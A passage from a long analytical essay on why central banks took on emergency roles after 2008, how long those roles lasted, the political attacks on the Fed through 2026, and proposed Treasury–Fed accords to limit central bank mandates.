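The example works only if the central bank has a duty to try, because that duty is why it bears the full loss of 100. The duty is clear in Tucker's own example, a slump, when a central bank with a goal for inflation or employment has to do something. It was less clear with Bear Stearns and AIG, because section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend to them without requiring it to. Officials had to work out from goals for the whole economy whether to lend to one company, which left them more choice than Tucker's account suggests.

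The central bank also needs a usable tool. *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis* (Liang and Metrick, 2018) lists the American agencies' crisis tools, and only the Fed's were suited to a failing insurer or investment bank.

A more effective central bank tool makes waiting more tempting for the government. If the central bank in the example could reduce the loss only to 85, the politician would lose 42.5 by waiting and 40 by acting, so the government would act.

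The law must also leave the central bank room to act. If the legal trouble and criticism from acting alone came to more than 60, it would stand aside. Mabbett and Schelkle (2019), in *Independent or lonely?*, compare the law in the United States, the euro area and Britain. They expect divided politicians to write tighter limits in advance, because they may not be able to agree later on how to rein in a central bank. The ban on ECB lending to governments fits this, as do the limits on Fed lending to firms that are not banks. British law was much less detailed, since a government with a majority in parliament can usually change the rules. Even the tighter laws had gaps. The Federal Reserve Act, for instance, neither authorized the Fed to buy corporate bonds or bank loans nor forbade it.

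Finally, some other body must be able to act, but only at the risk of serious political damage. The dollar swap lines do not meet this condition, because the Fed would have been the one to provide them even if Congress had been willing to act.

Mabbett and Schelkle trace the political damage to veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a decision needs. These include the president and both houses of Congress in the United States, and the member governments and some of their parliaments in the euro area. Disagreement among veto players protects a central bank's independence by making it harder for them to overrule the bank, but it also makes it harder for them to help. Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, one of the ECB's architects, warned in 2004 against confusing independence with loneliness.

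### Can the central bank wait too?

Mabbett and Schelkle are less sure of Tucker's assumption that politicians can count on the central bank to act. They compare a financial crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The central bank wants the government to pay for failing banks, and the government wants the central bank to keep lending to them. If neither gives way, the financial system crashes. A central bank can therefore gain by stressing or even exaggerating its legal limits until politicians believe it will not step in.

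They do not have to be certain of this. Suppose the politician in the worked example thinks the central bank will stand aside with probability q. A politician who waits will then lose 20(1 − q) + 50q on average, which is more than the 40 lost by acting if q exceeds two-thirds. The tactic fails against a politician who would lose 45 by acting, because even a certain crash would not make that politician act.

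The Bank of England may have won such a contest. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied on short-term borrowing in markets that froze in August 2007. The Bank could have lent to it with the approval of the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, or offered loans to all banks without asking him. At first it did neither. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, argued that easy loans would lead banks to expect a rescue whenever they took too much risk. Northern Rock's depositors eventually queued to withdraw their savings.

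The government could legally order the Bank to lend, but ministers feared that investors would react badly if it did. The government eventually put more capital into its banks than any other in the European Union.

Mabbett and Schelkle conclude that the Bank forced the government to step in. But King may simply have believed his own argument, and the Bank had to lend more freely as the crisis deepened. The delay also helped cause a bank run, so holding out was a damaging way to get ministers to act.

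The ECB used its position more openly. In May 2010, according to Mabbett and Schelkle, it insisted that governments create a rescue fund before it would do more. Henning's *The ECB to the Rescue* (2014), based on interviews, finds that the ECB used the crisis to extract promises of economic reform and new euro-area institutions. Henning's *The ECB as a Strategic Actor* adds that governments were too divided to agree in advance on a division of work with the ECB, so the two sides bargained during the emergency.

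A late 2011 column on VoxEU, a website for economic policy research, went further and claimed that the ECB had deliberately let Italy's borrowing costs stay high to force Italian politicians to act. The column argued that Berlusconi would still have been prime minister if the ECB had capped Italy's ten-year interest rate at 5%. That may be true, but it does not establish the ECB's motive. The ECB had legal doubts about buying bonds, and senior German members opposed the purchases.

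Tucker thinks that a central bank should never stand aside to put pressure on governments, because doing so takes a power that belongs to the elected legislators who gave it its mandate. He would rather it asked them what they wanted. In a 2018 interview for Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he said that the ECB acted legally in 2012 but in a way that nobody had foreseen, and that it should have asked the Council of Ministers whether governments wanted it to rescue the euro.

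Draghi did get private support from the leaders of the four largest member states at the June 2012 summit, according to Mabbett and Schelkle. A private conversation is a weak substitute for a public decision, because voters cannot hold anyone responsible for it. But a public decision would not necessarily stop governments from waiting. If approving the central bank's rescue added 5 to the politician's total in the example, it would come to 25, still well below the 40 for acting. The politician would still leave the work to the central bank, though voters would at least know who had agreed to it.

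### Waiting or paralysis?

A ban is useful if governments are waiting but disastrous if they are paralyzed, so it matters which held them back. The best inside account of the American side is *The Financial Crisis* by Phillip Swagel (2009), an assistant secretary at the Treasury until January 2009. Swagel reports that in March and April 2008 he and a colleague wrote a memo on what to do if the banking system ran short of capital. The government could buy banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee. They had in mind a fund of $500 billion.

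The memo went through more than a dozen drafts, but the Treasury did not take it to Congress because officials saw no chance of approval. They believed Congress would act only if Paulson and Bernanke could say the financial system was about to collapse, and they thought it might be too late by then.

Congress could still act quickly on other economic measures that year. The Bush administration proposed a stimulus in early January 2008, and it became law by mid-February. The government then sent households nearly $100 billion in rebates, mostly by July. Congress could spend money when voters liked the purpose, so the obstacle was that helping banks was unpopular.

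The Fed's success also made action seem less urgent. Swagel writes that when the Fed began lending to securities dealers in March, the Treasury and many Wall Street economists thought this had removed the risk of another sudden collapse. This is close to what Tucker describes, except that the Treasury was misjudging the danger more than exploiting the Fed. American politicians were probably close to paralysis, but once Lehman had failed and the danger was obvious, Congress did pass the rescue bill, though only after the House had rejected it once.

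Swagel is defending his own department and admits that his paper may look self-serving. His account of what Congress would have refused is also untested, because nobody asked Congress.

Euro-area governments had motives for leaving the task to the ECB, but they also faced real obstacles to acting themselves. IRIS's *Germany vs. the ECB*, a commentary from a French research institute, says that the ECB's help let governments hide their inability to agree on a solution. But some governments disagreed with the policy, so they were not waiting for someone else to carry it out. Buiter's *Central banks* (2014) blames Germany's refusal to use government spending against the slump on official hostility to Keynesian economics, the view that governments should spend more when private demand collapses. In Tucker's example, the minister and the central banker agree on the remedy, but in Europe they often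 did not.

### Other explanations

Tucker was a central banker during the crisis, and he gives a flattering account of his former colleagues as doing their duty after politicians failed to do theirs. Central banks may also have acted because this was their original job, because their officials wanted prestige or a larger role, or because financial interests shaped the response. These explanations can overlap, but each leads to somewhat different expectations.

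| Explanation | While the government is not acting | Once the government is ready to act | Terms of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians left the task to the central bank | The central bank stretches its powers | It hands over work | Whatever the law will bear |
| It was the central bank's original job | It uses its ordinary powers | It lends until the panic ends | Loans to sound borrowers on good collateral |
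| Officials wanted prestige or a larger role | It moves willingly into new fields | It tries to keep the work | Demands beyond its mandate |
| Financial interests shaped the response | It protects banks and their creditors | Creditors stay protected, whoever pays | More generous than ending the panic required |

#### The original job

Much of what central banks did was lending of last resort, which is an ordinary part of their job and did not depend on governments failing to act. When lending between banks dried up in August 2007, the ECB was the first major central bank to respond, and it could do so through its regular operations. The Fed's auctions of loans to banks were equally ordinary.

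In an even older tradition, described in an article from the Economics Observatory, the central bank carries out the government's financial policy. That tradition might cover more of the work, because helping the government to borrow or to rescue a company would be nothing new. But legislators had since made central banks independent and given them narrower goals, so the tradition doesn't prove that the work was still theirs.

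The explanation fails for the most disputed actions. The Fed needed its emergency power to finance Bear Stearns's mortgage assets, and the European Central Bank's advice to Italy on pensions was not a form of lending in a panic.

#### Prestige and a larger role

In the early 1960s, the economist Milton Friedman claimed that central bankers cared most about avoiding accountability and achieving prestige. Tucker thinks Friedman missed that officials can gain prestige by exposing themselves to public judgment. But he accepts that being the only people able to act can become "intoxicating", and mentions that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until 2006, was known to admirers as the Maestro.

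Tucker also thinks the problem grows each time a central bank uses its powers this way. A politician who has watched it steer credit to end a recession may next ask it to steer credit towards good causes. Central bankers who enjoyed the praise for ending the recession may be less inclined to refuse. Tucker's mechanism can therefore create the ambition that a rival explanation would treat as the cause of the central bank's wider role.

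In 2008, Bernanke seemed to want to share the burden. Mabbett and Schelkle quote him as saying that the Fed lacked the resources and that democratic legitimacy required Congress to take control. They consider this somewhat disingenuous, since the Fed could have done more and wanted Congress to share the blame. Even so, an official trying to enlarge his institution's role would hardly have asked Congress to take over part of it. The Fed's new lending programs after the rescue bill are harder to reconcile with reluctance, although the panic was far from over.

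The ambition is easier to see in Europe. Buiter, then an economist at Citigroup, thinks political failure forced central banks into their new roles. He also complains that their officials lectured governments on budgets and economic reform, and made some of their help conditional on particular policies. The Nation's *A More Imperfect Union* argues that the European Union's new regime of austerity and budget oversight reflected the ECB's priorities as much as Germany's.

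But the ECB repeatedly asked governments to create bodies that could take over the rescue work. It wanted to influence governments more than it wanted to do their work. Banking supervision was an exception, since governments gave that job to the ECB.

#### Financial interests

The Week's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout*, an opinion piece that draws on the historian Adam Tooze, argues that American officials wanted above all to restore the financial system to much the same state as before, with as little public scrutiny as possible. Swagel, who is not a neutral witness because he was Paulson's colleague, rejects the idea that Paulson was looking after Wall Street.

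But some of Swagel's own evidence supports the critics. He says that insuring a bank's assets is economically similar to buying them, but much less visible and so politically easier. If a government buys an asset worth 60 for 100, anyone can see the subsidy of 40. If it guarantees that the asset will bring in 100, the subsidy is the same, but the government pays it later. A Fed loan that the borrower can repay by handing over the collateral works like such a guarantee. Swagel recalls that politicians took some time to realize that the Fed now bore the risk on $29 billion of Bear Stearns's assets, and that this realization influenced later rescue plans.

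Secrecy of this kind could explain why both banks and ministers would prefer help from a central bank. It would also fit Tucker's account, because a subsidy that voters cannot see is politically easier to give than one that parliament has to approve.

The banks' gains alone do not show that they had captured the officials who rescued them. Mabbett and Schelkle use the term "financial dominance" for a situation in which the central bank has to keep lending because the financial system would otherwise collapse. Officials in that position help banks whether or not they sympathize with them. Records showing that officials rejected a cheaper way to stop the panic in order to protect creditors would be better evidence of capture. The generous treatment of AIG's trading partners and of the Irish banks' senior bondholders raises that suspicion, but in both cases officials could point to a real danger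 of wider panic. A simple story of capture also doesn't fit the lack of such protection for Lehman's creditors or the Bank of England's refusal to make easy loans at the start of the crisis.

#### What the comparison between countries adds

Financial interests may explain who received help and on what terms, but they do not explain well why its source differed between countries. Britain also had large and influential banks, yet its government bore the main cost of recapitalizing them. That government could count on a majority in parliament, whereas in the United States and the euro area several bodies had to agree before anyone could spend money. British central bankers also had no obvious reason to care less about prestige than others did. The pattern supports the view that central banks do more where politicians find it harder to act.

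Three central banks are a small sample, and Mabbett and Schelkle call their study exploratory. King's strong views on rescues may have mattered as much as Britain's political system. Britain also continued to rely on the Bank of England despite having a decisive government, and the Bank went on to buy large amounts of government bonds to support the economy.

The ECB's record supports a mixed explanation. Its purchases of Italian and Spanish bonds in August 2011 filled a gap that governments had left, as Tucker's account predicts. But that gap was a shortage of money, and the ECB could have filled it without making its wider demands on Italy. ECB officials' wish to influence governments explains those demands better.

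## Whether the emergency roles lasted

A central bank may give up a task it took on in a crisis once the crisis ends. How much central banks gave up after 2008 depends on what one counts. Lending and asset-purchase programs can close, and legislatures can withdraw legal powers. But investors may keep expecting a rescue even when no program is open, and the balance sheet can stay large for years after the panic ends.

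### Programs

The Fed closed its 2008 lending programs fairly quickly. The programs for securities dealers, money market funds and commercial paper ended on 1 February 2010, the loan auctions ended in March, and the consumer loan program stopped lending in June. Most borrowers had already left because private lenders had become cheaper. The Fed revived several of these programs in 2020 and added new ones, but by August 2026 it held less than $1 billion of the 2020 programs' assets.

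Five of the Fed's dollar swap lines became permanent. The lines set up during the 2008 crisis expired in February 2010, but the Fed reopened several that May, when the Greek crisis made dollars scarce again. In 2013, it turned its lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland into standing arrangements. Foreign central banks hardly use them in calm times. The Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2026) lists $123 million outstanding on 19 August 2026, compared with the 2008 peak of $586 billion.

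Central banks have also kept returning to bond purchases. According to figures in *Is Bessent Right About the Fed?* (Buiter, 2025), the Fed bought $1.725 trillion of mortgage bonds, Treasuries and housing agency debt in its first round, from November 2008 to March 2010. It began three more rounds, in 2010, 2012 and March 2020. The ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015 and started another program in 2020. The Fed's first round was a response to a panic, but it made the second and third rounds of purchases after the panic was over, mainly to speed up a slow recovery.

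Before 2008, the Fed met sudden demands for cash with short-term loans, which were easier to reverse than bond purchases. In *The Fed's Balance Sheet under Burns, Miller, Volcker, Greenspan* (2026), the financial blogger Wolf Richter describes two episodes. From mid-November 1999, the Fed lent heavily in case computers failed at the turn of the millennium, and its balance sheet was back to its earlier size by the end of January. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the balance sheet grew by almost 20% and shrank again within days. In both cases, the Fed used overnight repurchase agreements, which are loans against securities that the borrower repays the next business day. To shrink its balance sheet, the Fed only had to stop making new loans, whereas a thirty-year bond stays on the balance sheet until it matures or the central bank sells it.

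### The gilt purchases of 2022

The Bank of England showed in 2022 that a central bank can buy long-term bonds in an emergency and still sell them quickly. On 23 September, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, known as gilts, and the interest rate on thirty-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in a few days.

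The rise put many pension funds in danger because they had bought gilts with borrowed money. Suppose a fund held gilts worth 100 and had borrowed 75 to buy them. If their price fell by 20%, the gilts would be worth 80 and the fund's own stake would shrink from 25 to 5. Its lenders would immediately demand more collateral, and a fund without spare cash would have to sell gilts. If many funds sold together, the price would fall further and lenders would demand still more collateral.

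On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. It later doubled the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts but refused to extend the deadline, though pension funds asked for more time. It bought £19.3 billion in total, far less than the £65 billion its original limits allowed. It began selling the gilts on 29 November and had sold them all by 12 January 2023.

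This was market-making by Cecchetti and Tucker's test, because the Bank sold the bonds once trading had recovered. The deadline also mattered politically, because the government could not count on the Bank to hold down its borrowing costs after 14 October. On that day, Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed her finance minister and dropped a large part of the tax plan. The deadline was only one reason, since her party and the bond market were also pressing her, but her reversal fits the prediction that politicians act sooner when they cannot leave a problem to the central bank.

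But the operation was small compared with the Bank's other purchases. The Bank had bought £895 billion of bonds since 2009 to support the economy, without setting a date to sell them, and it still held more than £500 billion in late 2025.

### Legal powers

Legislators took some emergency powers away and made others permanent. Congress tightened section 13(3) in 2010, but the same law gave the Fed a larger role in supervising financial firms. Euro-area governments made the ECB a bank supervisor in 2014.

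The Fed's power to pay interest on reserves has probably done most to preserve its new way of working. When banks have far more reserves than they need, they compete to lend them out, and overnight interest rates fall towards zero. The Fed can prevent this by paying interest on reserves. If it pays 3.9%, for example, banks have little reason to lend to each other at 2%. Congress had planned to allow these payments from 2011, but the bank rescue law brought the date forward to October 2008. The Fed could then create trillions of dollars of reserves and still raise interest rates to fight inflation, without first selling its bonds.

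The ECB widened its own role without a new law. In the summer of 2022, it was about to raise interest rates for the first time in eleven years, and investors began to demand much more interest from Italy than from Germany. On 21 July, the ECB announced the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI), under which it can buy a country's bonds if that country's borrowing costs rise in an "unwarranted, disorderly" way. The ECB set no limit on the size of the purchases.

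A government must meet four conditions: broadly follow the EU's budget rules, have no severe economic imbalances, keep its debt sustainable, and carry out reforms it has already promised to the EU. Unlike under OMT, it does not have to agree a rescue program with the other euro-area governments first. The ECB considers assessments of these conditions by the Commission and other bodies, but its Governing Council decides whether a country qualifies.

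The TPI is less intrusive than the ECB's 2011 letter to Italy, because its conditions come from published EU rules and the ECB makes no new demands about pensions or wages. But it gives the ECB more power than OMT did. The ECB no longer has to wait for elected governments to approve a rescue, and it judges for itself whether a country's debts are sustainable and whether its interest rate is fair.

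That judgment can be political. On the day of the announcement, Draghi, by then Italy's prime minister, resigned after his coalition collapsed. Investors who demanded higher interest rates from Italy that week might have been panicking, or they might have had good reason to expect weaker economic policies from the next government. The ECB had not bought any bonds under the TPI by the end of 2025, so nobody knows how strictly it would apply the conditions.

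### The expectation of rescue

It is hard to measure how many people expected rescues after 2008, but those who did were often right. The Fed rescued money market funds in 2008 and had to rescue them again in March 2020, even though regulators had changed the funds' rules in between.

In March 2023, depositors ran from Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender that had lost money on long-term bonds when interest rates rose. The government protected all its depositors, including those with balances far above the insurance limit. The Fed opened a new program under section 13(3) to prevent runs on other banks. It lent for up to a year against government-backed bonds and valued them at face value, even if their market price was much lower. A bank could borrow 100 against a bond worth 80 in the market and 100 at maturity. The Fed could also demand repayment from the bank's other assets, which reduced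 its risk, but Bagehot probably would not have considered a bond valued this way good collateral.

The program stopped making new loans after a year, as planned, and banks repaid the money. But depositors had seen the authorities protect balances that the law did not insure. The next time a bank of that size gets into trouble, large depositors may expect the same treatment, which gives them less reason to check how the bank invests. Buiter complains more generally that central banks made emergency loans too cheaply and so encouraged reckless lending.

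### The balance sheet

The Fed's balance sheet shows the clearest lasting change. The table gives its total assets. The figures for the last two dates come from FRED's *Assets* (2026), which reproduces the Fed's weekly releases.

| Date | Total assets, $ billion |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 | about 900 |
| 2 December 2015 | 4,478 |
| April 2022 (peak) | about 8,965 |
| 10 December 2025 | 6,539 |
| 11 November 2026 | 6,759 |

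By November 2026, the Fed had reversed just over a quarter of the growth in its assets between 2007 and their peak. As a share of annual national output, its assets had fallen from over a third to about a fifth, compared with about 6% in 2007. They have also started growing again, because in December 2025 the Fed stopped shrinking its holdings and began buying short-term Treasury bills so that banks would not run short of reserves.

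Some of the growth is unrelated to the crises. In August 2026, banknotes made up $2.4 trillion of the Fed's liabilities, about three times as much as in 2007, because people in the United States and abroad want to hold more dollars. The Treasury also kept $0.9 trillion in its account at the Fed, where it once kept a few billion. Banks' reserves, which were tiny before the crisis, were $2.9 trillion and accounted for about half of the total increase.

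The Fed is replacing some of its riskier assets, a change Goodfriend would presumably have approved of. In the year to August 2026, its holdings of mortgage bonds fell by $186 billion and its holdings of Treasury bills rose by $342 billion. But it still held $1.9 trillion of mortgage bonds, more than it bought in its entire first program, so it was still supporting home loans eighteen years after it began doing so as an emergency measure.

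The purchases also led to losses, because the Fed now pays more interest on reserves than many of its bonds earn. The release for August 2026 lists a negative liability of $223 billion, which mostly reflects accumulated losses. The Fed has to earn that money back before it resumes full payments to the Treasury. The government therefore has less to spend, although Congress never voted on the purchases.

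The Fed cannot easily return to its old size because banks have adapted to the new one. They hold large reserves partly to satisfy rules that regulators wrote after 2008. The Fed tried to shrink its balance sheet before the pandemic, but in September 2019 the cost of borrowing cash overnight suddenly jumped and it had to start lending again. Campbell (2026), in *To shrink the balance sheet, Fed must move past 2019 fears*, describes avoiding a repeat as the main difficulty in trying again. The emergency measure has therefore lasted because banks came to depend on it and withdrawing it could cause a new emergency, whether or not central bankers wanted a larger role.

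### Bessent's charge and Buiter's reply

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that all this had endangered the Fed's independence. In *The Fed's 'Gain of Function' Monetary Policy* (2025), he compared the tools of 2008 to a laboratory experiment that had escaped.

He accused the Fed of continuing to buy bonds after the panic had ended, raising house and share prices and so helping people who already owned them. The purchases also influenced which industries received credit, a decision he thinks belongs to markets and elected officials. He added that the Fed supervises banks while lending to them and setting the interest rates that determine their profits, and he would move most supervision to other agencies. As evidence of the Fed's overconfidence, he pointed out that in 2009 it forecast 4% growth for 2011, when the economy grew by 1.6%.

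Bessent also used the phrase "only game in town". He wrote that presidents and members of Congress had come to expect the Fed to rescue them from their own bad decisions. This is close to Tucker's theory. It also puts part of the blame on elected politicians, which fits poorly with the essay's main claim that the Fed endangered itself.

Buiter, who earlier blamed political failure for drawing central banks into new roles, agrees with much of this. He thinks most of the purchases after March 2020 went beyond what was needed to repair markets, and that they pushed investors into riskier assets. He also doubts that the Fed's goal of moderate long-term interest rates could justify buying bonds when markets are working normally. But he says Bessent overlooks the central bank's role as market maker of last resort, which Buiter defends as long as the central bank later sells the bonds.

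Bessent and Buiter differ more in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Bessent wants the Fed to use quantitative easing only in true emergencies and "in coordination with the rest of the federal government". Buiter accepts cooperation but warns governments not to push a central bank into actions outside its mandate. He would remove the temptation to buy bonds by replacing cash with digital central bank money for everyone. A central bank cannot cut interest rates far below zero now because people would withdraw their money as cash, which pays 0%. Without cash, the Fed could charge holders of digital money interest in a slump and support the economy with interest rates alone. Few politicians would want to defend that charge to savers.

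In *Scott Bessent, Sleazy Smearer*, the economist Paul Krugman rejects Bessent's account of the years after 2008. He argues that the Fed was doing its job when it bought bonds to fight the worst slump since the Depression. Krugman is right about the purpose, but the mortgage bond purchases had fiscal effects even though they served a legal goal.

### Warsh before and after becoming chair

Kevin Warsh shared many of Bessent's objections long before he replaced Powell as Fed chair in May 2026. He was a Fed governor during the 2008 crisis and left in 2011. Richter says Warsh resigned in protest against the second round of bond purchases, though he had voted for it in November 2010. Warsh later argued that large bond holdings distort markets, and he called for a new agreement between the Fed and the Treasury.

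As chair, he has moved slowly. He set up a task force on the balance sheet, one of five groups reviewing how the Fed works. According to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026), he expects its recommendations to reach the Fed's policy committee early in 2027 and accepts that there are no quick fixes. A large reduction in the balance sheet would require new methods of controlling short-term interest rates and looser rules on how much cash banks must hold. Some people think looser rules would make banks riskier.

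Even a bold plan, in which banks gave up two-thirds of their reserves and the Fed sold bonds to match, would cut the Fed's assets by almost $2 trillion to about $4.8 trillion, still more than five times their level before the crisis. Warsh also needs a majority on a committee of twelve. His first months suggest that the balance sheet is hard to shrink, even for a determined critic.

### The campaign against Powell and Cook

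While Bessent was criticizing the Fed's bond purchases, President Donald Trump was demanding lower interest rates. He visited the Fed in July 2025, only the fourth presidential visit in its history, according to Fortune (2025). In August, he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, because she had allegedly described two homes as her main residence in 2021 mortgage applications. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued.

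In January 2026, Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened to charge him over his Senate testimony about the renovation of the Fed's buildings. He called this a pretext and said the real dispute was over interest rates. In March, federal judge James Boasberg threw out the subpoenas after finding that their main purpose was to pressure Powell. Prosecutors closed the investigation in April.

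On 29 June, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. As Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reported, Chief Justice John Roberts found that Trump had not given her the legally required chance to answer the charges. The court did not decide whether the charges were true.

On the same day, the court allowed presidents to fire the heads of other independent agencies without giving a reason. It overturned a 1935 precedent and exempted only the Fed, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The Fed's legal protection is now much stronger than that of other agencies, but a president can still use its requirements to guide a second attempt at removal.

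Trump has done roughly that. In August, the White House told Cook that he was again considering firing her, and in October he appointed a committee to investigate her. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported that the committee would hold a closed four-hour hearing at the White House on 5 November. The White House later moved it to 14 December, after the Fed's last policy meeting of the year. On 6 November, lawyers for both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyer has since said that Cook will not attend the hearing unless the White House makes it fairer, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook was still in office in late November.

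### Cause or justification?

The Fed's expansion through bond purchases does not seem to have caused these attacks. Cook joined the Board in May 2022, a month after the balance sheet peaked, so she never voted for a round of quantitative easing. The case against Powell was about a building project. Trump's public complaint about both of them was that interest rates were too high, and in April 2019 he had urged the Fed to restart its bond purchases.

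Presidents also want low interest rates for reasons unrelated to what the Fed did in 2008. A rate one percentage point lower on $30 trillion of debt saves the government $300 billion a year once it has replaced its old bonds. Nixon pressured Burns before the 1972 election, when the Fed had a small balance sheet and had made no emergency loans to companies for decades. Trump also fired officials at agencies unrelated to banking, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which suggests he wanted more control over the government in general.

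The timing of the second campaign against Cook is less conclusive. The Fed raised interest rates in September 2026 under Warsh, and the investigation followed in October. Krishna Guha, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump blames a hostile Board for constraining Warsh. But the White House had already written to Cook in August, before the increase.

Bessent's motives may differ from Trump's. In April 2026 he said the Fed should wait before cutting rates (Semafor, *Bessent*, 2026), and he defended Warsh after the Fed raised rates. His criticism of the Fed could therefore be sincere even if Trump mainly wants cheaper borrowing. The New Left Review, a socialist journal, argues instead that Bessent wants the Fed to use its powers for the president, not to have fewer powers.

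The expansion did make the Fed harder to defend. NOTUS, a Washington news site, interviewed former Fed economists and other experts who agreed with many of Bessent's criticisms but did not trust the administration to act on them. Ellen Meade, who worked at the Fed for many years and admires it, said that it could have avoided getting to this point by being smarter. People like her would normally defend the Fed without reservations. Bond purchases gave the Fed's opponents a respectable argument against it, though this was probably not their main reason for attacking it.

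Expansion may also have made the Fed more valuable to control. A president who dominated the Board in 2006 could have pushed down short-term interest rates. A president with the same control today could also press the Fed to buy government debt or mortgage bonds on a scale nobody imagined then. Trump clearly sees the appeal of such purchases, since in January 2026 he told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to make home loans cheaper. But he also chose a chair who wants the Fed to own fewer bonds, which would be an odd choice if he mainly wanted to use its balance sheet.

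## Rules for keeping central banks within their mandates

Before Kevin Warsh became Fed chair, he suggested that the Fed and the Treasury agree in public on how large the Fed's balance sheet should be. Such an agreement is one way to keep a central bank within its mandate. Legislatures have also written limits into law, courts have judged whether central banks obeyed them, and some finance ministries have promised to cover a central bank's losses.

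### The Accord of 1951

The model for Warsh's idea dates from the Korean War. Since 1942, the Fed had held the interest rate on long-term Treasury bonds at 2.5% to help the government borrow. A thirty-year bond that pays 2.5% is worth only about $82 per $100 of face value to an investor who wants 3.5%. To keep the price near $100, the Fed had to buy every bond that investors would sell at that price. It paid with new money, so it could not control how much money it created.

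President Harry Truman wanted to keep this arrangement even though inflation had passed 8%. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?* describes how the dispute became public. After Truman met the Fed's policy committee in January 1951, the White House announced that the Fed had pledged its support. Fed officials had made no such commitment, and Marriner Eccles, a member of the Board, leaked their record of the meeting to the press. On 4 March, the Treasury and the Fed announced in one sentence that they had reached "full accord". A longer agreement, still unpublished, committed the Fed to move gradually, and the two did not fully separate until 1953.

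The Fed's legal independence dates from the Banking Act of 1935, which removed the Treasury secretary from the Board and gave its members 14-year terms. The Accord was an agreement, not a law. Scholars quoted by Brookings stress the difference because a president could order the Treasury to drop an agreement but could not repeal an act of Congress.

The Accord held up poorly under political pressure. Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, writes in *Federal Reserve Independence* that President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Fed to keep rates low while he paid for the Vietnam War and new social programs. The Fed's chairman delayed an increase until December 1965. Arthur Burns, a later chairman, gave way to Nixon. Plosser blames these episodes for much of the inflation that followed. But the Fed did stick to buying mainly Treasuries, which still made up about 90% of its assets in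 August 2007.

### The joint statement of 2009

The Accord dealt with money creation and left open which private borrowers the Fed might support. Goodfriend proposed a second accord to cover this in 1994, but nobody took it up until the Fed was already lending on a huge scale. On 23 March 2009, the two institutions issued a joint statement, the Treasury and Federal Reserve's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Preserving Financial and Monetary Stability* (2009). It contained four principles:

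1. The Fed and the Treasury would cooperate to repair credit markets and prevent failures that could damage the whole financial system.
2. The Fed should avoid credit risk and credit allocation. It should lend against good security and try to improve credit conditions broadly, leaving decisions about who gets credit to the fiscal authorities.
3. The Fed's rescue measures must not stop it from using monetary policy to pursue stable prices and high employment.
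4. The two would work with Congress on a legal procedure for dealing with failing firms that were critical to the financial system.

The Treasury also promised that "in the longer term" it would try to take the Maiden Lane companies off the Fed's balance sheet or wind them up.

The second principle had little effect. Five days before the statement, the Fed had more than doubled its planned purchases of mortgage bonds, and it kept buying afterward. This was easy to defend because the statement objected to favoring "narrowly-defined sectors" and the American mortgage market is enormous. The Treasury also never took over the Maiden Lane companies. Plosser concludes that the statement did not meaningfully constrain either institution. He is right about lending, but the fourth principle did lead Congress to create a procedure for failing firms the following year.

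### Accords with a deadline

Goodfriend (2014), in *The Case for a Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord for Credit Policy*, proposed a stricter rule to Congress. The Fed would hold only Treasuries, apart from occasional short loans to solvent, supervised banks against good collateral. It could make other loans only if the fiscal authorities agreed beforehand, and only as bridge loans with a guaranteed "take-out", meaning that another lender had already promised to repay the Fed.

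Suppose the Fed lent $30 billion to a failing investment bank over a weekend. The Treasury would already have promised to take over the loan a few weeks later, so the Fed could lend quickly while the Treasury bore the risk.

Goodfriend did not want to ban credit policy completely, because he thought it had been useful in the crisis. His main complaint was that nobody knew its limits. That uncertainty gave private firms less reason to protect themselves and the government less reason to prepare its own response.

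His plan requires the Treasury to guarantee a take-out, which it cannot do without money from Congress. It had no money for this purpose in March 2008, so his rule would have blocked the Bear Stearns loan. The plan is better as an argument for Congress to set up a fund in advance than as an arrangement between the two agencies.

Plosser would replace section 13(3) with a procedure that has fixed deadlines and starts when the Treasury asks the Fed for help. If Congress had not already set money aside, the Treasury would have 30 days to get its approval. The Treasury would then have 14 days to take over whatever the Fed had bought, in exchange for Treasury bonds. If Congress refused, the Fed would have to sell the assets within 60 days of acquiring them.

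The exchange would take place at book value. If the Fed had paid 100 for assets now worth 80, the Treasury would give it bonds worth 100, and the loss of 20 would show up at the Treasury, where Congress could see it.

Thirty days looks realistic, since Congress took 15 to pass the rescue bill in 2008. But if Congress refused, the Fed would have to sell during a panic, and investors who expected a refusal might pull their money out before the vote. Under Plosser's plan, every rescue could involve a vote as alarming as the House's first rejection of the 2008 bill.

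These accords also do little to keep Congress from using the Fed's money for its own purposes. One of Goodfriend's 1994 principles was that Congress should not take the Fed's assets to reduce the federal debt. Congress nevertheless took almost $20 billion of the Fed's surplus through a highway law in 2015 and another $2.5 billion through a budget law in 2018.

### Warsh's proposed accord

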